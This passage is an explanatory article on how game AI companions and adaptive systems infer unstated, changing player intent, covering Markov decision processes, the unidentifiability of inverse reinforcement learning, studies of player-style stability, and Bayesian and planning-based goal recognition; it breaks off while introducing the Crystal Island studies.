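# Aligning game AI agents with what players want when it is unstated, depends on the situation and changes

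## What is player intent, and why is it hard for a game agent to serve?

Many games include software that helps the player, such as a companion that fights alongside them, an assistant that fetches and builds, or a hidden program that adjusts the difficulty. Player intent is what the player is trying to achieve at a given moment, including conditions they leave unsaid. The software helps only to the extent that it acts on this intent, which is hard because players rarely spell it out, mean different things in different situations, and change their minds during play.

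All of this happens even in a small maze game, *Collaborative Ghostbuster*, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues describe in *CAPIR* (2011), a paper on computer-controlled helpers. The human player controls a shepherd, a program controls the shepherd's dog, and together they have to clear a maze of three ghosts within 300 turns. Only the shepherd can shoot, and a shot does damage only from three steps away. When either character comes within four steps, a ghost flees nine times in ten and otherwise moves at random, so it is usually on the move before the shepherd has it in range. The dog's only job is to cut off the escape routes. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a dog that wandered at random, the shepherd chased ghosts around obstacles, and often the game ended only because the ghosts happened to walk into dead-end corners.

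The shepherd can move and shoot but has no command for telling the dog which of the three ghosts to target, so the program has to infer the target from the shepherd's movements alone. Commercial games have the same problem. A player of *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, a horror game that adapts to the person playing it, got lost in one area, and the game treated the time he spent there as a wish to stay and gave him more related content. *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2020) cites this case to show how much a program's estimate of intent can differ from what the player wants. The story comes from one player's forum post, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

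The dog's program also cannot look up what a move means, because that depends on where the shepherd is. A step north brings the shepherd closer to one ghost from one junction and to a different ghost from the next. In the fourth of the game's five test levels, the shepherd could be heading for any of the three ghosts along one path, and the dog was slow to help there.

A player's goal can also change during play. The shepherd sets off for a ghost in the far corner, sees another blunder into a dead end close by, and turns round. The evidence that the program has gathered in favour of the far ghost is now misleading. An earlier mathematical framework for assistants, by Fern and Tadepalli, assumed that the human keeps one goal throughout an episode. Nguyen and colleagues dropped that assumption so that players could change their minds midway. The assumption fitted people poorly anyway, since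 Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, list goals that are "contextual and change over time" among the basic features of human life.

### Instruction, goal, intention and preference

People often don't distinguish between these four in everyday speech, but a helper that confuses them will help with the wrong thing. Zhu and Ontañón separate several of them using Don Norman's theory of how people act, which is foundational in human-computer interaction. Norman divides an action into seven stages, which Zhu and Ontañón condense to five for games. The player starts with a goal, which is often vague, such as catching a ghost. The player then forms a more specific intention, such as approaching the ghost from the west while the dog guards the other exit. Next, the player acts on it by taking several steps and a shot. The player then perceives and interprets what the game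 shows in response, and finally evaluates the outcome against the goal. If the ghost has escaped, the player repeats the cycle with a different approach or a different ghost.

According to Zhu and Ontañón, an outside observer can see a player's actions and the stage of perception and interpretation, but not the goal, the intention or the evaluation. Counting perception as visible seems generous, because a program has a record of what it put on the screen but not of whether the player noticed it or how she interpreted it. The dog's program works from the positions on the board and the shepherd's moves.

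An instruction is an action the player takes, so it is evidence of intent rather than the intent itself. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) notes that most games coordinate computer-controlled allies through basic orders such as "Attack", "Patrol" and "Hide", and says the main challenge is getting allies to act on the player's behaviour without specific orders. Even a perfectly obeyed "Attack" leaves open which ghost to attack, from which side, and whether it matters if the other two scatter. Player intent, in the sense used here, includes these details. It is broader than Norman's intention to act because it covers both the goal and the conditions on reaching it that the player would insist on if asked, though most methods model only the goal.

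A preference is a longer-lasting liking, such as for challenge or exploration, that shapes which goals a player takes up. Preferences are hard to read from play because games reward only some behaviour. In *Avian*, an educational game about bird watching, Zhu and Ontañón wanted to predict each player's style and found that most players acted in the same style. That style was the way to win, and most of the game's content supported it. After the designers added space for explorers to discover and an online gallery for sociable players, players were spread more evenly across the styles.

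A player's preferences can also conflict with her goals. Zhu and Ontañón describe TAEMILE, a learning project whose players tended either to finish quests or to explore, although mastering the subject takes both. Its designers used a model of each player to nudge her towards the other behaviour. Whether that served her depends on whether one counts her preference or her goal, which can't be determined from the play data.

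### Serving, winning and imitating

Three kinds of software face this problem. A teammate agent is an AI-controlled character that acts beside the player in a shared game, as the dog does. An assistant works on a task that belongs to the player, such as finishing a house. Other systems have no character and adapt the game itself. *Serious Games and AI* (2023) gives the example of *Left 4 Dead*, a zombie shooter in which a program tracks what the players do and adjusts the coming waves of enemies to keep up rhythm and tension. Commercial games have shipped with such programs, but Zhu and Ontañón point out that it is very hard to detect whether they have served the player, since that may require a program to recognise whether the player is engaged, which is an unsolved problem.

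An opponent is simpler to judge because it has a score to maximise. Most research on modelling players has concerned opponents, according to *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning*. In *Collaborative Ghostbuster*, winning and serving the player are similar goals, since the level ends only when all three ghosts are dead, but they still differ. A dog that always ran for the nearest ghost might be following a sensible plan for the level but keep abandoning the ghost that the shepherd had half cornered. And a player who is showing the game to a friend may not care how many turns the level takes.

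Imitating a player is also different from serving the player's intent. *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling* compares two ways of building programs that play in a human style: "clones", which are trained on records of human play, and "personas", which pursue scores an expert defined for each style. The personas captured human decision styles as well as the clones did. This is useful to a designer who wants simulated players, but an agent that copies the player well is not necessarily a good partner. For example, a dog that copied the shepherd perfectly would walk up to the ghost from the same side, without a gun, and leave the other exit open.

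### The dog's problem in mathematical terms

A program needs the situation described in numbers, usually as a Markov decision process. Nguyen and colleagues describe the four parts of this process for a version of the game with a single ghost.

The state is everything about the present position that bears on what happens next: here, the squares on which the shepherd, the dog and the ghost stand. An action is a choice available in a state. Nguyen and colleagues treat the moves of the shepherd and the dog as one joint action, so that four directions each give sixteen combinations. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state; the shepherd and the dog go exactly where their controllers send them, and the ghost may not. The reward function is a numerical score for outcomes, used to represent what someone wants. In this game it is zero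 except on the move that kills the ghost. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the characters got there.)

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. Finding a good one takes more than the reward function, because almost every step the dog can take earns nothing at the time. What matters is the long-run value of an action, usually written Q:

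Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The value of action a in state s is an average over the states s′ that might follow, weighted by the transition probability T. Each s′ contributes the reward R earned on the way there plus the discounted value V of being there and playing as well as possible from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a kill scores 1 and γ is 0.9, a move that is certain to lead to a kill three turns later is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that is certain to lead to a kill ten turns later is worth about 0.35. A step that blocks a corridor can therefore be worth taking even though it scores nothing itself, because it can lead to a later kill.

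The calculation has to cover every state, and the number of states grows as m to the power n + 2, where m is the number of open squares and n is the number of ghosts. A maze of 100 squares has about ten billion states with three ghosts and a million with one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the level into three decision processes, one per ghost, and solve each before play begins. Each process has its own best policy and its own reward function, which gives a reward when that ghost dies.

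So the dog enters the maze with a worked-out plan for helping to catch each ghost, but it doesn't know which ghost the shepherd is after. The program represents this uncertainty as a belief, a set of probabilities over the player's possible goals, which starts at one third for each ghost. To update the belief as the shepherd moves, the program needs a human model, an assumption about how a player with a given goal would act. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the shepherd mostly, though not always, picks moves with a high long-run value for catching the chosen ghost. Inferring a person's goal from observed actions is called goal recognition.

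The three reward functions cover only which ghost dies and, through the discount, how soon. None of them expresses the intent of a shepherd who wants the ghost in the corner killed but also wants the dog to stay out of the line of fire. No amount of evidence about the target would reveal that second condition.

### Three timescales of change

What a player wants changes at several speeds, and the faster it changes, the sooner evidence about it goes out of date. A player's target within a level can change on any turn. A style of play, such as seeking out quests or wandering about, is commonly thought to last a session or longer, and preferences are thought to last months or years. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) mentions a similar, widely used hierarchy of play modes, play styles and play personas. However, the measurements do not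 fit these layers neatly.

A player's style can change within a single session. Valls-Vargas, Ontañón and Zhu (2015), in *Exploring Player Trace Segmentation for Dynamic Play Style Prediction*, recorded college freshmen playing *Solving the Incognitum*, a game set in a museum of fossils and minerals, for 21 minutes on average. Two researchers watched the recordings and labelled each player's style in each of four quests as goal-seeking, exploring, uninterested or other. Only 14 of the 55 players kept one style throughout. Some of the changes may reflect boredom rather than a new way of playing, since "uninterested" counted as a style, and players labelled goal-seeking rarely switched. Even so, a program that kept its label from the first quest would have been wrong about most of these players at some point in the session. Khoshkangini, Marconi and colleagues, in *Dynamically Extracting Play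 Style in Educational Games*, designed a framework for the same game that identifies the player's style anew each session and adapts the game to it.

Over a longer stretch, though, there is evidence of constancy. Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026), in *Change is Hard*, followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 ranked matches in both *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics*. The first is a team game in which players commit to a character before the match, and specialists tend to win more. The second deals out its pieces partly at random, and players who range more widely tend to win more. Chen and colleagues scored each player's breadth in *League of Legends* as

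F = 1 − (1/21) × Σ |Pmax − Pi|

where Pi is the share of matches in which the player used style i, out of 21 styles, and Pmax is the largest share. Someone who only ever plays one style scores about 0.05, someone who splits matches evenly between two scores about 0.55, and someone who spreads them evenly over all 21 scores 1. They built a similar score for the other game. People who ranged widely in one game tended to range widely in the other, although the two games reward opposite habits; incentives did not flatten the differences between players here as they had in *Avian*. The tendency is a moderate one. Breadth in *Teamfight Tactics* was the second most important predictor of breadth in *League of Legends*, ahead of the player's win rate, but the best model, with all its predictors together, explained only 22 per cent of the variation. Elite players also bent somewhat towards what each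 game rewards.

This does not contradict the museum study. Chen and colleagues averaged over dozens of matches to measure how much a player varies, not what the player is doing at a given moment. Someone who switches constantly can still have a stable habit of switching. Knowing that habit would help the dog judge how readily to expect a change of target, but not which ghost will be next.

Lasting preferences are the hardest to measure. Santos, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Do people's user types change over time?*, gave 74 people the same questionnaire twice, six months apart. It scores people on six types of motivation (Achiever, Socialiser, Free Spirit and so on), and 57 of the 74 had a different dominant type the second time. That count probably exaggerates the drift. The dominant type is the highest of the six scores, and a tie counts as a separate type. About half of the participants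 had a tie in the first round, so a one-point change in one answer could move them into a new category. The questionnaire also concerns gamification, the use of game elements outside games, and more than a quarter of the respondents did not play games at all. *The Consistency of Gamification User Types*, a study of 118 people over the same interval, also found the types unstable, though some were steadier than others. It found that a person's strongest tendency might not be enough to predict how they would change. A system that stores one label per player therefore discards information it would need later.

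## Why do a player's actions not settle what the player wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that, in every version of the task it studies, a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. This is true even when the observer knows the player's whole policy, so watching the same player in the same maze for longer does not reveal which reward function is the player's.

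Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), trace the ambiguity to three sources. If a player gets the same reward whatever happens, anything she does is optimal, so total indifference fits any behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change her decisions. And the same behaviour can be the best way to pursue two quite different goals. Only the third ambiguity harms the player, because rescaling leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged and a program can rule out total indifference by assumption.

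### Three steps down a corridor

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the ghosts in a maze stand still and the shepherd only has to reach one of them. A corridor runs east from where she stands. A side passage opens off it one step from her start, and ghost C is two steps up that passage. The corridor forks four steps from her start, with ghost A three steps north of the fork and ghost B three steps south. The shepherd walks three steps east.

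Whether she wants A or B, each of those steps was the best available, and she has gone from seven steps away to four. If she wants C, she has gone from three steps away to four, because she walked past the opening and will have to come back. That is poor play but plausible, since she may not have noticed the opening or may have thought the way to C lay further on.

A program that assumes flawless play rules out C after the second step and cannot tell A from B before the fork. A guess made at the fork is late, because the dog has to be standing at the far exit when the shepherd arrives. Ng and Russell suggested breaking ties by preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This does not separate A from B, because they are mirror images. It also suits C badly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),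 a review of the field, relays the objection that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. Under C, the player has missed a turning, so the demonstration does not meet that assumption.

A maze with A and B in opposite directions from the start would help more, because her first step would show which one she wanted. More generally, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if two agents share a reward function, choose with a known degree of randomness and face sufficiently different environments, their behaviour determines that function up to an added constant. Games make it easier to observe players in different environments, because every new level is another environment.

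However, the proof assumes that the reward function stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption when it extends the idea to one person in an environment that varies over time. A player's liking for quick kills may well last from one level to the next, but a target does not, because the ghosts of one level are gone by the next. A reward function that fits the player's behaviour on the old level is also not guaranteed to fit it on the new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, point out that reward functions which explain the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

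### Opposite goals, same moves

These proofs take it as known how well the player turns wishes into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function R and a "planner" p, which converts a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error, so it is a complete human model. An observer who already knows the policy π looks for pairs that satisfy

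p(R) = π

and there are far too many of them. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, if only because one possible planner produces π from anything. What is worse, the observer can take whichever pair seems right and reverse both halves. Let the reward function be −R, and let the planner −p treat any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In the maze, one pair describes a competent shepherd who wants the ghosts dead. The reverse pair describes a shepherd who wants them alive but always makes the worst possible move for keeping them alive. Both would walk and shoot identically in every possible maze, so watching the shepherd play new levels cannot show which description is right.

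A program cannot rule out the seemingly absurd second shepherd just by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a thing. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs to that program, so the competent shepherd and the inept one are about equally simple. The simplest explanations are empty ones, such as a player whose only reward is for doing whatever she does. A description of a real person is longer because it has to include which turnings she misses and how often.

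Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The measure also depends on the choice of programming language, so the result does not hold for a sufficiently contrived language. Still, the practical stakes are high. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a helper does, there is a reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The player's moves alone cannot rule out that reward function.

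### What assumptions and records of play can add

Nobody watching the shepherd play would think she was on the ghosts' side, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants.

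A game designer can build in several of these assumptions, as the dog's program does with its three possible targets and its mostly competent shepherd. Bayesian inference can then use the shepherd's moves as evidence of what she wants. This seems to me to work well for the inept shepherd. It works less well for the player who walked past the opening, because it depends on whether people make mistakes the way the program assumes.

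People can make the same mistake repeatedly, but the usual method of inferring preferences from actions treats mistakes as random, with serious ones rarer than minor ones. A program that uses this method will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. For example, a shepherd who overlooks every dimly lit opening looks the same as one who never wants the ghosts behind those openings.

*Predicting Personas Using Mechanic Frequencies and Game State Traces* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence from *MiniDungeons 2*, a turn-based game in which a hero crosses a dungeon of monsters, treasure and traps to reach the stairs. The researchers used three artificial players: one runs for the stairs, one kills every monster first, and one collects every treasure first. To vary the records of play, they made each artificial player act randomly a quarter of the time. Classifiers trained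 on these records failed on records of human play, whereas classifiers trained on human records did well. At least in this game, then, adding random actions to a sound plan did not imitate human play well.

But the labels on the human records also came from the artificial players. At each step of a person's game, each artificial player searched for one second and chose a move. A person who agreed with the monster killer on more than half of the moves was labelled a "monster killer", and could get the other labels too. Green and colleagues then replaced these labels with the players' own descriptions, from a questionnaire, of how they play. They reported that the classifiers "utterly fail" to predict these descriptions.

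Green and colleagues count this in favour of computed labels. A helper's designer might count it against them, since the helper is meant to serve the player, but the questionnaire was crude. It covered only general habits, and players completed it before play began. They rated themselves so highly that the first scoring rule gave more than 70 per cent of the records all three labels, so Green and colleagues compared each person with the average respondent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the mismatch as a caution.

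Records of play contain a player's moves but not the player's goals, so someone has to label the goals. Zhu and Ontañón note that even researchers who watch a player for a long time cannot always tell what the player intends. Collaborative filtering, the method behind many product recommendations, avoids this labelling by assuming that people who agreed in the past will agree again, but the resulting model is not tuned to the individual. Designers cannot use either data or assumptions to identify a goal they left off the list of possible goals.

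### How games distort the evidence

When a player got lost in *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, the game mistook his poor progress towards one goal for good progress towards another. In Norman's theory of action, he faced a "gulf of execution", meaning that he did not know what to do next. To an observer, a player in that position can seem to be lingering. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly criticise economists who infer preferences directly from choices, since failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail.

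A player who keeps trying the same locked door may be lost, but a program can use that clue only if being lost is among the explanations it considers. The extra content the game added in response also gave the player more to look at, so any further time he spent in the area was an even less reliable sign of whether he had meant to stay.

In *Avian*, the bird-watching game, players knew what they were doing, but the prize for winning made their preferences hard to infer. Zhu and Ontañón argue that choices reveal preferences only when players can choose with little outside influence. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a player, that only one style of play wins, and that her liking for any style is worth between 0 and 3. She will pick the winning style whatever her tastes are. Her choice is rational, but an observer can't learn from it which style she likes best.

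The redesign let players make progress in several styles. That removes the 10 from the comparison, so the choice depends on the likings. Styles were more evenly spread afterwards, as one would expect if players had begun to follow their tastes. However, new content also attracts people simply by being there, and Zhu and Ontañón report no check against the players' own accounts. Kalmanlehto observes in *Game Studies* that playstyle is hard to tell apart from strategy and habit, and that it differs from them in having an aesthetic motive for playing one way instead of another. In the first version of *Avian*, that motive could hardly show in how people played.

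Designers who start from a theory of player types can guard against this by checking before release that each type has something worthwhile to do. They can't make that check if they plan to derive the types from the data, because they don't yet have a list of types.

A game also limits what players can express. Zhu and Ontañón contrast the "true actions" a player would like to take with the actions the game offers. Money is part of the reason for the difference, since each option may need its own artwork, animation and voice acting. To save money, designers use false choices and storylines that split but soon rejoin, which make players feel they have more influence than they do. A program that treats every such choice as a sign of preference may infer too much from a decision with no consequences.

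A player's actions can be misleading when a game offers few choices. In *MiniDungeons 2*, the hero can step in four directions or throw a javelin. Goblins chase the hero on sight, and the player cannot choose to hide from them or bargain with them. A player who would have preferred to leave the goblins alone may end up killing several, and the record will list the kills. More choices would let players express more, but Zhu and Ontañón warn that people intensely dislike having too many options.

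### Player types as a shortcut

Goal recognition is the direct way to infer a player's intent. Zhu and Ontañón also describe an indirect way, which involves identifying what type of player someone is and inferring from that what they are likely to want. Researchers have proposed many sets of player types. The best known is Bartle's division into killers, socialisers, achievers and explorers.

Cowley and Charles (2016), in *Adaptive Artificial Intelligence in Games*, explain that player types supply information that skill cannot. Many adaptive games set the difficulty by the player's skill. But in one established scheme, a "Conqueror" wants very high challenge and a "Wanderer" wants little or none, though the two may play equally well. A game that responds only to skill risks alienating both. Cowley and Charles nevertheless regard a play personality as dependent on context, and they call for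 constant monitoring.

Most players of the museum game *Solving the Incognitum* changed style between quests, so a fixed label suits few of them. The original analysis covers 55 players, though Zhu and Ontañón's diagram of the changes shows 58. Across the 220 combinations of player and quest, the observers recorded 87 cases of goal-seeking, 65 of exploring, 44 of lack of interest and 24 of "other", which included confused players.

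Valls-Vargas and colleagues then trained programs to predict a player's style as the game went on. A program trained on a single overall label per player was right 42 per cent of the time, while guessing "goal-seeking" every time would match 40 per cent of the quest labels. The first figure is an average over playing time, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the single label seems to have added very little. Training on a separate label for each quest raised the accuracy to 55 per cent. Adding the style predicted for the previous quest as an input raised it to 61 per cent in the best version.

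A player's recent style helps predict the next one, but even the best program was wrong nearly four times in ten. The theory of learning behind the project had treated style as a lasting trait, and Zhu and Ontañón leave open whether the theory was mistaken or the measurement was inaccurate. A helper should use a player's type as a first guess and revise it quickly if the player's actions contradict it. Even a correct guess does not identify the player's goal, since classifying someone as an explorer does not reveal which fossil she wants to see.

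### Players who have not made up their minds

All these methods assume that the player has a goal to find, which the museum data give some reason to doubt. In the first quest, 30 of the 55 players (55 per cent) were labelled as exploring, but across the three later quests exploring accounted for only 35 of 165 labels (21 per cent). Some of the early explorers may have been finding out what the museum held before deciding what to do there. Others may have lost interest later, so the figures cannot establish whether players began without a goal.

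*How the Players Get Their Spots* studied ten people playing a specially written text adventure, in which they could read poetic passages slowly or explore faster and solve puzzles. Their playing styles consolidated at particular moments of discovery, such as solving an early puzzle, though they also brought past experience and attitudes to the game. Ten people and one prototype cannot show how common this is, but before solving the puzzle, a player may not yet have had a settled style for a program to detect.

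On a more optimistic account, the player has a preference from the start but has yet to discover it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who samples many genres of film before realising that she likes thrillers most. They prove that what an observer can infer while she is still learning depends on how she learns.

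Suppose first only that a player's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite, but cannot tell how much she values anything else. If she picks puzzles every time, she may love puzzles and hate reading, or she may like both equally. Both explanations fit her choices perfectly, so the observer cannot tell whether reading would satisfy her if the puzzles ran out.

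Her less favoured choices are more informative if their frequency reflects how much she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by making the probability of each action a proportional to exp(β R(a)), where R(a) is her current estimate of its reward and β sets how consistently she picks what she rates highly. Once her estimates have settled, the observer can compare any two actions a and b by how often she picks them:

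R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(p(a) / p(b))

If she chooses puzzles 60 per cent of the time and reading 30 per cent, the difference in how much she values them is ln 2, or about 0.69, when β is 1, and half that when β is 2. We can infer the size of her preference from her choices only by assuming how consistent she is, so the earlier difficulty remains in a milder form. These results are proofs and involve no human subjects, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their second model does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

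Their mathematics also requires a true reward function that the player's estimates can approach. If solving a puzzle creates the taste for puzzles, no such function existed beforehand. Some players also never settle on a goal because they don't want one. Cowley and Charles describe people who just want to wander and enjoy the game world.

Players who are wandering, undecided or lost can all leave the same meandering track. The dog's program would assign each of them a target, because its probabilities cover only three ghosts and must add up to one. Adding "no target yet" as an option would help only if the program also had a human model of how a player moves when she has no target.

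## How does a program infer a goal from play?

The usual approach is to list the goals a player might have, work out how probable each goal makes the moves she has made, and shift belief towards the goals that fit. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the shift:

P(g | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ … aₙ | g)

The left side is the belief in goal g after n actions. P(g) is the prior, the belief in g before the player acts. The last term is the likelihood, the probability that a player who wanted g would have taken those actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so the beliefs add up to one.

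In the earlier example with three ghosts, suppose the priors are equal and the target stays the same. Each step towards ghost A has a probability of 0.6 if the shepherd is after A, and 0.2 if she is after B or C. After one step towards A, the belief in A rises from 0.33 to 0.60. A second step takes it to 0.82, a third to 0.93 and a fifth to 0.99. Each step triples the odds on A against either rival, so five steps multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 would have produced the same beliefs, because only the ratio between the likelihoods matters.

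In the corridor with a fork at the end, the shepherd's first step suits all three ghosts, and the next two, past the opening to C, suit only A and B. The same likelihoods now give 0.47 each to A and B and 0.05 to C. If the program had assumed flawless play and ruled out C, no later evidence could have raised C's probability, because zero times anything is zero. Giving each of those two steps a likelihood of 0.2 under C lets the program recover. If she notices her mistake and walks two steps back, all three ghosts return to one third, and her first step up the side passage raises C to 0.60.

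The same ratios can also help explain a program's guess to the player. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) look for the observation with the greatest "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the corridor, the first step has a weight of zero for A against C, while each of the next two has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1. The explanation would therefore be that she walked past the opening, and she could reply that she had missed it. In scenarios from *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, their program's explanations matched those people gave in over 73 per cent of cases.

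Priors matter most at the start. If only two ghosts remain and past play gives the nearer one a prior of 0.8, a single step towards the farther one raises the probability that the player is after it from 0.2 to only 0.43, and a second step raises it to 0.69. A good prior helps the program identify the goal sooner when the player does what she usually does, but delays it by a step or two when she doesn't.

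### How well does the player choose?

The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 stand in for a human model. A common choice is the noisily rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s to a player pursuing g, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same formula for a player's tastes, but with estimated rewards instead of long-run values. β again sets how consistently she picks the best action.

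Suppose the shepherd stands at a junction with three exits, each leading to a different ghost, and the ghosts keep still. The correct exit leads to a kill three turns later, which is worth 0.73 with a discount factor of 0.9. A wrong exit adds two turns, one to go in and one to come back, so the kill comes after five turns and is worth 0.59. If β is about 8, she is three times as likely to take the correct exit as either wrong one, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

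Doubling β makes the right exit nine times as likely as each wrong one, and one step then raises the program's belief in A to 0.82 instead of 0.60. A program that sets β too high for a beginner will therefore become sure of her goal too soon. If β is zero, all exits are equally likely, so the player's moves reveal nothing about her goal.

Under this model, the player also makes more mistakes when the ghost is far away. If the right exit led to a kill after ten turns and a wrong one to a kill after twelve, the values would be 0.35 and 0.28. The gap is smaller, so with the same β she would take the right exit only 46 per cent of the time. Early moves towards a distant ghost are therefore weaker evidence of her goal than the last few steps towards a near one. This is a problem for the dog, which needs to set off early.

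Multiplying the likelihoods step by step also assumes that the player's errors are independent once her goal and position are known, which is often false. A shepherd who has misread the map may take five steps in the wrong direction because of that one mistake. The program will count them as five separate pieces of evidence, so its probability of 0.99 will be far too high.

### Comparing moves with plans

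Programs differ mainly in where they get the likelihoods. Model-based methods derive them from a description of the game. Planning finds actions that reach a given goal, and inverse planning works backward from the actions to the goal that would have made them a sensible plan. The dog's program does this using the long-run values it calculated for each ghost before play began.

Ramírez and Geffner proposed in 2009 that an ordinary planner could do the same job, an approach called recognition as planning. A planner is a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions to a goal, given what each action requires and changes. In the probabilistic version they published a year later, the planner solves two problems for each goal g. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in order, and the cheapest plan that does not. Writing c₁ and c₂ for the two costs,

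P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (c₁ − c₂)))

This formula can be applied to the three steps down the corridor, with each step costing 1 and β set to 1. The cheapest route to C that includes those steps takes seven steps, because she has to walk back, while the direct route takes three. The likelihood under C is therefore 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02. If the corridor is the only way to A and B, every plan for either goal includes those steps, so c₂ is infinite and the likelihood is 1. With equal priors, A and B get just under 0.50 each and C gets 0.01.

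The method needs no records of play, and a designer can add a goal by describing it. But somebody has to describe the game's rules accurately in a formal language, and the planner has to run while the player is waiting for help. In *Probabilistic Goal Recognition in Interactive Narrative Environments*, Mott, Lee and Lester (2006) warn that a calculation lasting more than a few milliseconds could be too slow for an interactive story.

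More recent work does the heaviest computation before the game starts. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) describes DRACO, a program that learns one policy per goal by practising in a simulator. During recognition, it compares each observed action with what each policy would do in the same state, for example by measuring how many standard deviations apart they are. It averages these distances over the whole sequence, turns small averages into high likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule.

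DRACO's policy for a goal only has to resemble the player's pursuit of that goal more than her pursuit of any other, so it does not have to be optimal. Nageris and colleagues report that DRACO beat earlier methods, including Ramírez and Geffner's, in a grid world, and that its lead was much larger where movement was continuous. The approach suits games because a game is already a simulator. But DRACO was tested on simulated grids and a simulated robot arm, so the results do not show how well it would recognise the goals of a person who gets lost or changes her mind.

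High scores for model-based methods also call for caution. In *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020) attribute the near-100 per cent accuracy of earlier planning methods after very few observations to easy test problems. They built harder ones, including one where the two possible goals were tall towers of blocks that differed only in the top block. Whatever the method, an observer cannot tell which tower the builder wants until it is nearly finished. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when two ghosts are beyond the same fork.

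### Learning goals from records of play

Learned methods estimate the link between actions and goals from records of past play, so they don't have to assume that players are rational. Borrajo and colleagues illustrate the advantage with imaginary bank clients who open a savings account before buying a house, even though the account doesn't help them buy it. A planner has no basis for connecting the two, but a program trained on enough clients can use the account as an early sign of the purchase. Players have similar habits, such as emptying their bags before a hard fight.

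The learned methods need a lot of data. For most of their tasks, Borrajo and colleagues trained them on 10,000 example plans, which a planner, unlike a player, could generate on demand with the goals already labelled.

In *Bayesian Models for Keyhole Plan Recognition in an Adventure Game*, Albrecht, Zukerman and Nicholson (1998) ran an early test in a multi-user dungeon, a text-based adventure world shared by many players, with thousands of possible actions and locations. "Keyhole" recognition means watching players without asking them questions. They used dynamic Bayesian networks, which link quantities such as the player's quest, action and location in a graph and store the probability of each given the ones that influence it. The networks learned these probabilities from players' records. They compared how well several networks predicted the current quest, the next action and the next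 location, and reported high accuracy. They also found that simpler versions of the best networks ran faster without significantly changing the accuracy of goal predictions.

A designer then has to decide whose records to learn from. Zukerman and Albrecht (2001), in *Predictive Statistical Models for User Modeling*, distinguish between learning from a person's own past, which takes a lot of data on that person, and learning from other people, which works only if people behave alike. A Bayesian network can combine the two by starting with probabilities learned from everyone and adjusting them to the individual.

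A player's early records may not help much, though. In *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game*, Gold trained a program to tell whether a player was exploring, fighting or returning to town, by telling players which goal to pursue and counting their actions. For first-time players, a model trained on the player's own actions did no better than one trained on the experimenter's. Models trained on the same people's later attempts were significantly better than models trained on their first. People probably act more consistently once they know a game, so a model built from their first few minutes describes how they play only while they are learning.

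### The *Crystal Island* studies

A group at North Carolina State University has run the longest series of experiments, using its game *Crystal Island*, in which the player investigates a disease outbreak at a research station. For the 2006 study, Mott and colleagues recorded more than 15 hours of play by 40 people. The game had 20 goals, 300 possible actions and over 50 locations. An on-screen message told players which goal to pursue next, so the researchers always knew which goal a program should infer.

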